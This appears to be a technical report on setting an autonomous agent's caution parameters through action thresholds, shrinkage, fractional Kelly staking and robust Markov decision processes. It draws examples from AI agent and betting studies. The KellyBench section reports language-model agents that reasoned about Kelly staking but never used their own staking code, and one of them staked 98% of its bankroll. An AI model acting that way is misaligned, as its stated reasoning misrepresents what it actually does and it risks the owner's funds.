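# Setting an autonomous agent's caution to fit its deployment environment

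## What a caution parameter is and when one default is not enough

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that acts in an environment without a person approving each step. Examples include robots, insulin pumps, trading programs, and newer agents built on language models, which book travel, edit code and tidy mailboxes. A caution parameter is a number that sets how careful such an agent is. A developer can ship the same parameter values to every customer, or set them separately for each environment where a copy of the agent will work, using measurements taken there. Which approach works better depends on how much the environments differ and how well anyone can measure the differences.

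### Three kinds of caution parameter

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the degree to which designers mean an agent to run without its user's involvement. On the fourth of their five levels the user is only an approver: she may list beforehand the actions that need her consent, and the agent does the rest alone. The reason for giving up step-by-step approval is practical. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, called explicit confirmation of every step often impractical, and asked instead for an agreed scope: which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. (OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026 with one built around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.)

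An *action threshold* is the minimum probability of being right that an agent requires before it acts. A mailbox agent might delete a message only when it is at least 98% sure the user does not want it. With a threshold of 99.5%, the agent would leave more junk in the inbox but delete fewer messages the user wants.

A *budget fraction* is the share of a limited resource, such as money, battery charge or time, that the agent may put at risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant proposes a $4,000 limit on its total spending before booking a business trip to London. If the firm has $40,000 to spend on travel that quarter, the budget fraction is one tenth. For repeated bets with known odds, the Kelly formula gives the fraction that makes a budget grow fastest.

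An *escalation threshold* is the probability of being right below which the agent hands the decision to a person. It differs from an action threshold, below which the agent does nothing. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an expense agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions; the company would probably want a human to approve before the agent cancels any. A threshold of 95% would let the agent cancel subscriptions that are clearly unused on its own and send the doubtful ones to the finance office. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the time a person would spend on the decision.

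### Chance, ignorance and change

Engineers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of choices made in sequence. It has four parts. For the expense agent, the *states* are the possible lists of live subscriptions with their recent use. The *actions* are to cancel, to keep or to ask. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The *rewards* are numbers attached to each step, here the dollars saved less the cost of any disruption. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further memory of the past. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. If V(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn from state s onward, then

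V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, P the transition probability, the sum runs over next states s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The probabilities in P usually come from finite records. Suppose a firm's log holds 100 cancellations, five of which cut off a tool that somebody still needed. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. With 10,000 cancellations, the standard error would be about 0.2 points. The gap between the estimate and the true rate, due to limited data, is *estimation error*. But however long the log grows, the next cancellation still has roughly a one in twenty chance of cutting off a tool that somebody needs.

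Statisticians call the randomness of the single event aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance about the rate epistemic uncertainty. People easily confuse the two. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) singles out the shrinking error bar on an estimated rate, which some researchers informally class with randomness even though it concerns the estimate, not the event. The distinction matters for caution because more data reduces ignorance about the rate, but only smaller stakes, a backup or a second opinion will help against the randomness.

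The border between the two can move, though. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats it as a modelling decision about where to stop refining. If the firm started to record which staff were on leave, some of those one-in-twenty accidents might become predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would replace the pair with the narrower question of how much of the uncertainty further data could remove for a given decision and a given loss.

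Whether more data help depends on where they come from. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin fixes the outcome in situation 1. All the training data come from situation 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin. No amount of data from situation 0 helps predict the outcome in situation 1, but a single observation in situation 1 reveals it. Likewise, an agent's log of ordinary weeks may be no help in predicting the week of an audit. Young also shows that if the unusual situation appears in the data only rarely, the number of records needed is inversely proportional to its frequency. If it makes up one record in a thousand, a few hundred records help very little. A standard error computed from the ordinary weeks does not reflect this.

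*Drift* is a change in the environment after someone has measured it. Feng and colleagues allow for it in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its tools and environment. A change in either can void the certificate, such as a new tool that can alter a database or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Drift also affects how much history to use, because a longer log reduces estimation error but its oldest entries may describe an environment that has since changed.

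### Four ways to set the number

With a *global default*, every copy of the mailbox agent uses the same 98% threshold for deletions, which requires no local data. With a *per-environment setting*, the developer first studies a particular office, perhaps by letting the agent propose deletions for a month while people mark the mistakes, and then picks a threshold for that office. With *online adjustment*, the threshold changes during deployment, rising after a wrongful deletion and gradually falling after a period without mistakes. Online adjustment can follow a changing environment, but the agent has to make mistakes before it can correct for them, and a lucky run can lower the threshold too far.

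Any of the three can have a *floor*, a minimum level of caution that stays fixed whatever the measurements show. For example, the office might use measurements to lower its level to 96%, but never below 95%.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models combines a default, local changes and a floor. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can loosen or tighten its default behaviours within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits that operators set. The floor rules out severe or irreversible harm, even when somebody asks for it. Claude should be suspicious of an unverified message that would unlock riskier behaviour, but it can simply follow one that asks for more care. These rules contain no numerical thresholds, but the same structure would also work for numerical thresholds.

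Measurement alone cannot fully determine an agent's caution setting. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and environment, which is partly right. Two offices with identical logs may want different thresholds because a lost letter matters more to one of them. Below, "best setting" means the best setting for an environment given its owner's view of the losses.

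### The basic trade-off

Suppose each environment has a best setting θ, and these settings have mean M and variance B across all environments. A developer who measures one environment gets x, which equals θ plus an error with mean zero and variance E, unrelated to θ. Let the loss from using a setting c be (c − θ)², so being off by two units causes four times the loss of being off by one.

The best global default is M, and its average cost is the variance of θ around M, which is B. Using the measurement as it stands costs E. A developer can also mix the two and set

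c = M + w(x − M),

where the weight w runs from 0 (pure default) to 1 (pure measurement). The distance from the best setting is then w times the measurement error, minus (1 − w) times the environment's departure from the mean. As these two are unrelated, the average squared distance is

w²E + (1 − w)²B.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = B/(B + E). The loss at that weight is BE/(B + E), which is lower than both B and E whenever neither is zero.

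If the best action thresholds average 90 percentage points and typically lie two points from that mean, B = 4. If measurements are typically off by one point, E = 1. The mean squared error is then 4 for the default, 1 for the raw measurement and 0.8 for the best mixture, which puts a weight of 0.8 on the measurement. An office that measures at 94 should get 93.2. If the numbers are reversed, so that B = 1 and E = 4, the error is 1 for the default, 4 for the measurement and again 0.8 for the mixture, but the weight on the measurement falls to 0.2 and the same office gets 90.8. A developer who relied only on measurements would then have four times the mean squared error of one who used the default for every office.

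E also falls as data accumulate. If 20 observations give E = 1, then two observations give E = 10, and with B = 4 the right weight is 0.29. At 100 observations, the weight is 0.95. A new deployment should therefore start near the default and move away from it as its own record grows.

The formula is an old one in statistics, where moving individual estimates toward a common value is called shrinkage. A standard treatment is the opening chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, of Bradley Efron's *Large-Scale Inference* (2010). Efron uses A for what is B here, and B for the weight. The developer doesn't know M and B in advance and has to estimate them from the environments themselves, which is what "empirical Bayes" means. The chapter also covers this problem, and the added error is modest. With ten cases, a known mean and equal variances, estimating the spread from the data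 makes the expected squared error 20% higher than if the spread were known.

Efron's best-known example uses 18 baseball players, each with 45 turns at bat early in the 1970 season. He shrank their batting averages toward the group's average and compared the results with their averages for the rest of the season. The total squared error was 28% of the raw averages' error.

Shrinkage improves accuracy across the group, but it can make individual estimates worse. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) describes it as a deliberate bias accepted for better group performance. In a simulation in the 2010 chapter, with ten cases of which one lay far from the others, shrinkage improved the estimates for the nine and nearly doubled the squared error of the tenth (2.04 against 1.08). This is serious for an agent because the outlier may be a hospital in a group of offices, and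 the shrunk setting would be too lax for the hospital. Efron's remedy is to cap how far any estimate may move from its own measurement, which in the baseball data loses only about 10% of shrinkage's advantage. A developer could cap only the moves toward less caution, though this would lower average performance somewhat further.

### Where squared loss misleads

Under squared loss, a threshold two points too high is as bad as one two points too low. In practice, too little caution often does more harm than too much. Suppose that each point on the lax side is nine times as bad as a point on the strict side, and that the loss is proportional to the distance from θ. The best choice is then the 90th percentile of the plausible values of θ, which θ has only a 10% chance of exceeding, rather than their mean. If everything follows a normal distribution, the office measured at 94 in the first example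 should get 94.3 instead of 93.2, and an office that nobody has measured should get 92.6 instead of 90. The safety margin is larger where less is known, so a default equal to the average best setting is too lax for the places that have to rely on it.

This doesn't justify raising every threshold. Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among Claude's possible faults, and OpenAI raised the safety concern that people who must confirm trivial actions can fall into the habit of confirming everything. Past some point, a stricter escalation threshold leads people to approve more actions but review them less carefully.

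An average across offices can hide irreversible harm, because small gains in forty offices can outweigh a wiped archive in the forty-first. OpenAI advised preferring reversible actions, such as archiving old mail instead of deleting it, and making backups before any irreversible step. Irreversible actions are also rare, which makes their risk hard to measure. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, only 0.8% of tool calls (single uses of an outside program by an agent) appeared irreversible. At that rate, a log of 1,000 calls contains about eight. If one irreversible call in ten went wrong, all eight would still go well 43% of the time. A clean log of that length is therefore weak evidence for reducing caution, and irreversible harm is the clearest case for setting a minimum level of caution.

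Finally, a good measurement can become a bad one if the best settings drift. Suppose B is still 4, E is still 1, and the best settings are as widely spread as before, but an office's best setting today has a correlation of only 0.5 with its best setting on the day of measurement. Using the old measurement raw now gives a loss of 5, compared with 4 for the default. A mixture that keeps the weight of 0.8 gives a loss of 4, no better than the default. The best weight has dropped to 0.4, and the lowest possible loss has risen to 3.2. Finding that correlation requires measuring the same offices again.

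## Fractional Kelly betting: what share of a budget to risk

Repeated betting is the simplest setting for working out what share of a budget to risk, because the outcome is measured in money and the best stake can be found with basic calculus. Suppose an agent bets repeatedly on the same kind of event, each time staking a share f of its current budget. It wins with probability p. A win earns b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, and a loss loses the stake. A win therefore multiplies the budget by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.

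### The stake that grows a budget fastest

Maximising the expected budget would be a bad goal. Whenever the bet is favourable, the expected budget is largest if the agent stakes everything every time, and then the first loss ends the game. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Laboratories proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. The budget after many bets is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and over a long run the growth per bet settles at

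g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The logarithms are natural ones, so a growth of 0.005 means about 0.5% per bet. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f),

and solving for f gives the full Kelly stake,

f* = (bp − (1 − p))/b.

The numerator is the average profit per dollar staked, which gamblers call the edge. At even money, b is 1 and the stake is 2p − 1, so an agent that wins 55% of its bets should stake 10% of its budget on each. If the edge is zero or negative, the agent should not bet.

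The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Kelly's rule forbids any stake that the bettor believes has even a tiny chance of wiping out the whole budget. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) describes an extreme case: if a bettor models returns with a distribution that has no limit in either direction, the best stake is zero, however favourable the bet looks in the data. Most complaints about the rule, however, are that its stakes are too large and make the budget swing a lot.

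### Half the stake for three quarters of the growth

For small stakes, log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, and the growth formula becomes

g(f) ≈ mf − vf²/2,

where m is the edge and v is the average squared return per dollar staked. This is a parabola with its peak at f* = m/v. An agent that stakes k times the full Kelly stake grows at 2k − k² times the maximum rate. The number k is the Kelly fraction. Half Kelly (k = 0.5) keeps 75% of the growth, and twice Kelly (k = 2) brings growth to about zero. The volatility of the budget is proportional to the stake, so half Kelly also halves the volatility.

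In the 55% example, exact growth per bet is 0.0050 at a stake of 10% (full Kelly), 0.0038 at 5% (half Kelly) and very slightly negative at 20%. After 1,000 bets, the median budget has grown about 150-fold at full Kelly and 43-fold at half Kelly. Results vary widely with luck, however, and a run one standard deviation below the median leaves about 6 times the starting budget at full Kelly and about 9 times at half Kelly.

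The approximation also holds fairly well for large edges. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, analyze an even-money bet that wins 75% of the time. Halving the stake from 50% of wealth to 25% lowers growth per bet from 0.13 to 0.10 but raises the ratio of growth to its standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.43.

So an agent that stakes half the right amount loses a quarter of its growth, and one that stakes double loses all of it. This matters because the agent never knows p and has to estimate it, so its full Kelly stake is only as accurate as that estimate.

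### Two markets with the same estimate

Suppose an agent bets at even money in two markets, North and South, with a separate budget for each. Its model estimates the win probability at 0.55 in both. This is correct in North, but the true probability in South is 0.52. Based on the model's estimate, full Kelly stakes 10% of the budget in each market. The table gives the true growth per bet at four stakes.

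| Stake | North (truth 0.55) | South (truth 0.52) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (full Kelly on the estimate) | 0.0050 | −0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 7% | 0.0046 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |
| 5% (half Kelly on the estimate) | 0.0038 | 0.0008 | 0.0023 |
| 4% | 0.0032 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 |

Using full Kelly everywhere means staking 10% on each bet, which is the best stake in North. In South, where the best stake is 4%, the agent typically loses money at 10% despite having an edge. After 1,000 bets its median budget is 36% of its starting value, while a 4% stake would have more than doubled it. Using half Kelly everywhere reduces log growth by 0.0013 per bet in North and by almost nothing in South, because 5% happens to be close to 4%.

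If the agent places equally many bets in each market, the best single stake is 7%, with an average growth of 0.0025. Staking 10% in North and 4% in South would average 0.0029, about 18% more. A per-environment setting could add no more than that here, and only if somebody already knows which market is which.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains how an agent with an edge can lose. At fair odds, a full Kelly bettor's growth equals the distance from the true probabilities to those implied by the odds, minus the distance from the true probabilities to the bettor's own. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Growth is therefore positive only if the bettor's model is closer to the truth than the odds are. In South, the even-money odds imply a probability of 0.50, which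 is two points from the truth, while the model is three points away, so growth is negative.

The model's estimates are identical for North and South, so the agent has to compare them with results to tell the two apart. The standard error of a win rate after n bets is about 0.5/√n, so a gap of three percentage points amounts to two standard errors only after roughly 1,100 settled bets. Until then the agent still has to stake something, and the sensible stake depends on how unreliable its estimate is.

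### Setting the fraction from estimation error

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, gives the Kelly fraction that maximises expected growth when the edge is only an estimate:

k* = s²/(s² + τ²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true edges across the bets or strategies the agent might consider, and τ is the standard error of its estimate of one edge. Li measures both in units of the standard deviation of the bet's return. For an even-money bet with a small edge, that unit is nearly 1, so s and τ can be treated as ordinary edges. The formula also assumes normal distributions and true edges that average zero across the candidates, as one would expect in a market where most ideas don't work.

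The derivation is short. If the agent stakes k times the full Kelly stake for its estimate, its expected growth is approximately

ks² − k²(s² + τ²)/2.

The first term is the profit from real edges, and noise adds nothing to it on average. The second is the loss from volatility, which includes τ² because noisy estimates move the stakes even when the real edge hasn't changed. Growth peaks at k*. At k = 1 it is (s² − τ²)/2, so full Kelly earns nothing when the typical error is as large as the typical edge, and loses money when the error is larger.

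Suppose true edges are typically 5 percentage points, so s = 0.05, and the agent estimates an edge from n past even-money bets, so τ is about 1/√n. The right fraction of the full Kelly bet is then 0.2 with 100 past bets, 0.5 with 400, and 0.8 with 1,600, so half Kelly is right only when the record is 400 bets long.

This is the shrinkage weight B/(B + E) again, with s² for B and τ² for E, so under these assumptions the best guess of the true edge is the estimate multiplied by k*. Betting full Kelly on that guess is the same as betting a fraction k* of full Kelly on the raw estimate. With 400 past bets and an estimated edge of 10%, an agent stakes 5% of its budget whether it shrinks the edge to 5% and bets full Kelly or keeps the 10% estimate and bets half Kelly.

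Morse shows in his research notes that something similar holds exactly for a single bet against a bookmaker. If a bettor gives weight k to his own probability and 1 − k to the one implied by the odds, the full Kelly stake on the blended probability is k times the full Kelly stake on his own. In South, the agent should have given its model a weight of 0.4. But the equivalence depends on shrinking the bettor's estimate toward "no edge". If the candidates in a market have a positive edge on average, the best guess lies between the estimate and that average, and no constant fraction of the raw stake will match the stake that guess implies.

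Because the two operations are the same, doing both reduces the stake twice for one reason, which Li warns against. If τ equals s, and a developer halves every estimate and then bets half Kelly, the agent stakes a quarter of the raw Kelly amount and earns only three quarters of the possible growth. This mistake makes the agent too cautious, and it is easy to make because different people may build the forecasting model and the staking rule. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes position-sizing layers that combine shrunk estimates with fractional Kelly scaling.

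A second reduction can be justified, because an owner who dislikes large swings may want smaller stakes even when the estimate is perfect. In Li's derivation, this preference divides the stake by a separate number and leaves k* unchanged, so the two reductions multiply. Bill Benter, who ran a computer betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, blended his model's probabilities with the public's and then bet a fraction of Kelly. That would be double counting only if the fraction was meant to correct an error that the blending had already removed. Developers can check this later if they record what each reduction is for.

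The two reasons come from separate lines of research. Hakobyan and Lototsky trace the study of fractional Kelly to MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko, whose 1992 paper examined the trade-off between growth and security, for instance the probability that wealth stays above a chosen path. MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba later set out the arguments for and against Kelly betting in *Good and Bad Properties of the Kelly Criterion* (2010). The standard reference on estimation error is Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013), which derives a shrinkage factor for bets with two outcomes. The shrunken stakes did better than raw Kelly stakes in a simulation and on tennis-betting data. Rising and Wyner, whose work Hakobyan and Lototsky summarise, connected the two lines by showing that a fractional Kelly investor with full information behaves like a full Kelly investor with shrunken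 estimates.

Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, treat fractional Kelly as a remedy for short-term risk only and call estimation risk an open issue. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, derived several modified stakes for a bettor with an uncertain win probability. The stakes were smaller than full Kelly in every case they studied, but the size of the reduction differed markedly with the choice of loss function, which reflects what the bettor wants to avoid.

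### What betting records show

*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of a fraction chosen for each environment. It compared staking rules on 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American basketball games and 32,000 football matches from leagues around the world. Each sport had its own prediction model. The horse-racing model was slightly more accurate than the odds, picking the winner 51.2% of the time against 50.3%. The models for basketball (68% against 70%) and football (52.3% against 53.7%) were less accurate than the bookmaker.

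For each sport, the researchers split the data into training and test parts. On the training part, they tried Kelly fractions between 0 and 1 and kept the one with the highest median final wealth, subject to a limit on how badly the worst 5% of runs could do. They then applied that fraction unchanged to the test part. The review calls this method adaptive, but this report classes it as a per-environment setting because the fraction differed between sports but did not change during a run. The researchers simulated 1,000 runs per sport, reshuffling the games and dropping a random tenth each time.

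| Sport | Full Kelly: median final wealth | Full Kelly: runs ending in ruin | Tuned fraction: median final wealth | Tuned fraction: runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | 4.11 | 0.6% | 3.39 | 0% |
| Basketball | 0.000009 | 100% | 2.4 | 0% |
| Football | 0.000000002 | 100% | 10.05 | 0% |

(Wealth is in multiples of the starting bankroll, and ruin means falling below 0.01% of it at any point.)

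The pattern fits the growth formula. Full Kelly worked where the model was closer to the truth than the odds were, and failed completely where it was further away. Hubáček and Šír (2020) explain in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* how a smaller stake can make money even with an inferior model. A bookmaker must quote a price on every match, while a bettor chooses which prices to take. If the bettor's errors are sufficiently unrelated to the bookmaker's, the bets on which they disagree can be profitable even though the bettor's model is worse overall. Full Kelly then stakes far too much on those bets, but a suitable fraction can still profit from them.

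Uhrín and colleagues conclude that fractional Kelly is the most suitable of the methods they tested, if the bettor tunes the fraction to the uncertainty of the problem. This is good evidence against using full Kelly as the default everywhere, but much weaker evidence against half Kelly, because full Kelly was the only fixed fraction they tested. They don't report what half Kelly would have earned in each sport or what the tuned fractions were, so the tuned fractions may all have been close to one half.

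Fixed half Kelly came last in a study of betting on Tokyo horse races. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, simulated betting on 6,000 races, divided into five groups of 1,200, with a starting wealth of 500. Average final wealth was 743 at half Kelly and 1,038 at full Kelly. It was 1,244 with the most cautious version of a robust method, which placed only bets that still looked good after allowing for the uncertainty in each horse's estimated probability of winning.

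Half Kelly bet on the same 493 races as full Kelly, with less than half the money on each, so it cut good and doubtful bets alike. The robust method instead avoided the doubtful bets and spent freely on the rest. Its most cautious version bet on only 250 races and staked an average of 21 on each, compared with 13 for full Kelly. Its total outlay was still about 15% below full Kelly's.

Five groups of races is a small sample, and average final wealth favors large stakes because one lucky run can dominate the average. The abstract of the published version, *Kelly Betting on Horse Races with Uncertainty in Probability Estimates*, reports simulated data instead of the Tokyo races, and allowing for estimation error improved returns there too. The Tokyo result should count as a modest counterexample to "half Kelly is always safer and nearly as good".

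### Language models with a bankroll

*KellyBench* tests whether language models can do all this themselves. Grady and colleagues gave five leading models from early 2026 a simulated bankroll, decades of football data and the bookmakers' odds, and had each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. The agents had to build their own prediction models and place at least one bet of a penny or more every matchday.

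Every model lost money on average, from 8% of the bankroll for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. Bad forecasts were the main cause, since each model's probabilities were on average less accurate than the market's on the bets it placed. No Kelly fraction can make a bettor without an edge profitable, and the best stake for most of these agents was probably close to zero. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent inferred this from its results and placed only penny bets for the rest of the season.

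Many agents also bet less cautiously than they had reasoned they should. Nearly all discussed Kelly staking, but nine of the 25 runs used no principled stake size, and seven wrote Kelly code that they never called. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, but its betting loop never used it, and the run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of the remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton.

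Luton illustrates why an agent should set its caution locally. The club had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league's match records, which started in 1993, contained none of its games. In the formula, τ was very large, so the right fraction was close to zero. In one run, the model GLM-5 identified its apparent edge on Luton's games as an artefact on the first matchday and excluded them for the season, but it kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams.

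Runs rarely adjusted their Kelly fraction during the season, though one run of Claude Opus 4.6 cut its fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. Runs that kept adapting, mostly by retraining their forecasts, lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never changed. But the strongest models did most of the adapting, so some of that gap exists because they were already better forecasters.

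*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when agents don't adjust their risk to their environment. The researchers followed several hundred language-model agents that traded crypto futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. They sorted 6,400 closed positions into six bands by the market's volatility over the previous day. Volatility in the top band was 5.7 times that in the bottom one, but median leverage, the size of a position relative to its collateral, was 5 in every band. The share of positions that were liquidated, or forcibly closed after losses had used up the collateral, was 0.7% in the calmest band and 4.3% in the most volatile.

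The Kelly stake is the edge divided by the squared volatility. If the edge were the same in every volatility band, positions in the most volatile band should have been about 32 times smaller than in the least volatile. Even if the edge grew in proportion to volatility, they should have been 5.7 times smaller. The agents lost money overall, so a strict Kelly bettor would not have traded. Leverage varied between agents because it followed a risk slider that each user set, but it did not adjust to market conditions.

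Asking the models to think about the danger did not help. Agents that stated how far the price could move before liquidation chose the same position sizes as the others, and had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues conclude that the fix belongs in the software that places the order. Kimi's unused function also suggests that a stake limit protects a budget only if every bet has to pass through it.

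### Is half Kelly good enough everywhere?

A practical bettor might find all this measurement excessive. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) calls the choice of fraction arbitrary, and gamblers have long settled on one half. The convention has real advantages. It needs no estimate of s, which a developer can obtain only from many other bets or environments, and it is forgiving. An agent that uses a fraction k when the best one is k* earns

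1 − (k/k* − 1)²

of the best possible growth. Half Kelly therefore earns at least 75% of it whenever the right fraction lies anywhere between one third and one. That is a wide range, and inside it a noisy measurement of k* could easily do more harm than good.

Below the range, half Kelly's returns fall quickly. It breaks even when the right fraction is one quarter and loses money when the right fraction is smaller. If true edges are typically 5 points, half Kelly loses money when the agent has fewer than about 130 past bets. With 100 bets, the right fraction is 0.2, and half Kelly loses money faster than the right fraction would make it. If true edges are typically only 2 points, as they might be in a more competitive market, half Kelly needs about 830 past bets to break even. Two agents with equally long records can therefore need very different fractions, and the newest deployments are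 the most likely to fall outside the safe range.

*never go full kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction in its comments, where uncertainty is given as a reason to bet less than Kelly by an amount that varies with the uncertainty, rather than to bet a constant fraction of Kelly. In Li's analysis, the right fraction is at most 1/(1 + u), where u is the number of parameters the bettor has fitted divided by the number that the data can support. A researcher who has fitted as many parameters as her data can support should bet at most half Kelly, and one who has fitted a quarter as many may bet up to 0.8 of Kelly. Someone who bets full Kelly on a raw estimate is in effect assuming that u is nearly zero.

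An agent's developer could cap the stake at half Kelly, starting the fraction near zero in each new market and raising it as settled bets accumulate. In South, the cap would barely reduce growth. In North, it would still reduce growth by a quarter long after the record had shown the model to be right, and the owner would have to decide whether protection against a later change in the market is worth that loss.

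## Robust Markov decision processes: how wrong the model may be

An agent that plans several steps ahead relies on an estimate of each transition probability in its Markov decision process. If those estimates are unreliable, it may not be able to reduce its stake as a bettor would, but it can use robust planning. The developer specifies how far the true probabilities might lie from the estimates, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case performance within that distance. This distance, called the radius, is the method's caution parameter.

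### The worst case inside a set

Write p̄ for the estimated probabilities of the next states after action a in state s. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains every distribution p that satisfies

Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ,

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and ψ is the radius. The sum on the left is the L1 distance. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common. Moving one percentage point of probability from one state to another adds 0.02, because the distance counts both the loss and the gain.

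The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The agent assumes the most harmful distribution in the set for each action, then takes the action whose worst case is best. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary equation. At a radius of 2, the agent plans as if every action led to the worst possible next state. For a radius ψ between these, the worst case is easy to find by moving ψ/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst one.

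The expense agent's log shows five mistakes in 100 cancellations. Suppose a cancellation saves $100 if nobody needs the tool and costs $1,000 if somebody does, while leaving the subscription alone has a value of $0. Cancelling then gains $45 on average at an error rate of 5% and breaks even at 9.1%. A radius of ψ raises the assumed error rate to 5% plus ψ/2. The agent therefore cancels if its radius is below 0.082 and otherwise leaves the subscription alone.

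### Rectangularity

Researchers picture the minimum as the move of an opponent called nature. The equation above lets nature choose separately for each state and action, a property known as rectangularity. A weaker version lets nature choose separately for each state only. Without some such assumption, the problem can become intractable. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), prove that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. With rectangularity, the agent can work through the states one by one.

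The rectangular planner is extra cautious because its separate worst cases may contradict each other. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) compares it to a chess player who prepares for the worst in every position independently, although some of those positions could never occur in the same game.

An example from Grand-Clément's notes puts a number on the loss. An agent starts in one of two states with equal chance, and a single unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1, governs both. In the first state, its best action earns 1 − p. In the second, it can play safe and earn 0 or take a risk and earn 2p − 1 on average. If the agent takes the risk half the time, its expected reward is

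½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. The two states hedge each other. A rectangular planner cannot use the hedge, because it assumes p = 1 in the first state and p = 0 in the second. It plays safe and can guarantee only 0.

An office has hedges of this kind too. If many staff are on leave, people take longer to miss a cancelled tool, but the finance office also takes longer to answer questions. A rectangular planner would assume that everyone is at work when it considers cancelling a tool and that everyone is away when it considers asking a question.

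### How data set the radius

The usual way to choose ψ is to make the set large enough to contain the true probabilities with high confidence. The standard formula is

ψ = √( (2/n) · ln(SA · 2^S / δ) ).

Here n is the number of times the log records action a in state s, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the true transition probabilities for at least one state–action pair lie outside their set. The factor SA is the number of state–action pairs, and it appears because the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. The factor 2^S is the number of subsets of the S possible next states, and it appears because the bound must limit the error in the probability of every subset.

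If all the uncertainty sets contain the true values, the policy's real return is at least its computed worst-case value. The developer therefore has a guarantee that this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the expense agent's model has ten states and five actions, so SA = 50, and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then ln(50 × 1,024 / 0.05), or about 13.8. With 100 records of a state-action pair, the radius is 0.53, and with 10,000 it is 0.053, where 2 is the largest possible distance between two distributions. With six records or fewer, the formula gives a radius above 2, so the set contains every possible distribution, as it would with no records.

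With 100 cancellations on record, the agent has to assume an error rate of 31% instead of the 5% it observed, so it stops cancelling. With 10,000, it assumes 7.6% and cancels. The change comes at about 4,100 records. The same software would therefore behave differently in two offices with the same error rate but logs of different lengths, which is the simplest form of a per-environment setting.

The confidence level affects the radius much less than the length of the log does. If the developer accepts a 50% chance of error instead of 5%, the radius at 100 records falls only from 0.53 to 0.48. The number of states matters more than the confidence level. With five actions and 100 states instead of 10, the same radius requires 5.7 times as many records for each state-action pair, and there are ten times as many pairs.

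### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

These sets are often far larger than the decision requires. The expense agent only needs to know the chance that somebody still needs the tool. If it tested that rate alone, strictly enough to cover all 50 pairs, it could cancel after fewer than 500 records. The standard set requires 4,100 because it also covers errors that don't affect the decision, such as confusing two next states that are equally good.

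*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) explains why a set that contains the true probabilities makes the agent more cautious than necessary. Such a set protects every policy and every possible valuation of the next states at once, but the agent will follow only one policy, with one valuation, and needs protection only for that pair.

They propose two Bayesian replacements. The developer starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which transition probabilities are plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with the log. The plain Bayesian set is the smallest L1 ball around the average that holds the required share of the updated distribution. A computer finds it by drawing 1,000 sample models and measuring each one's distance from the average.

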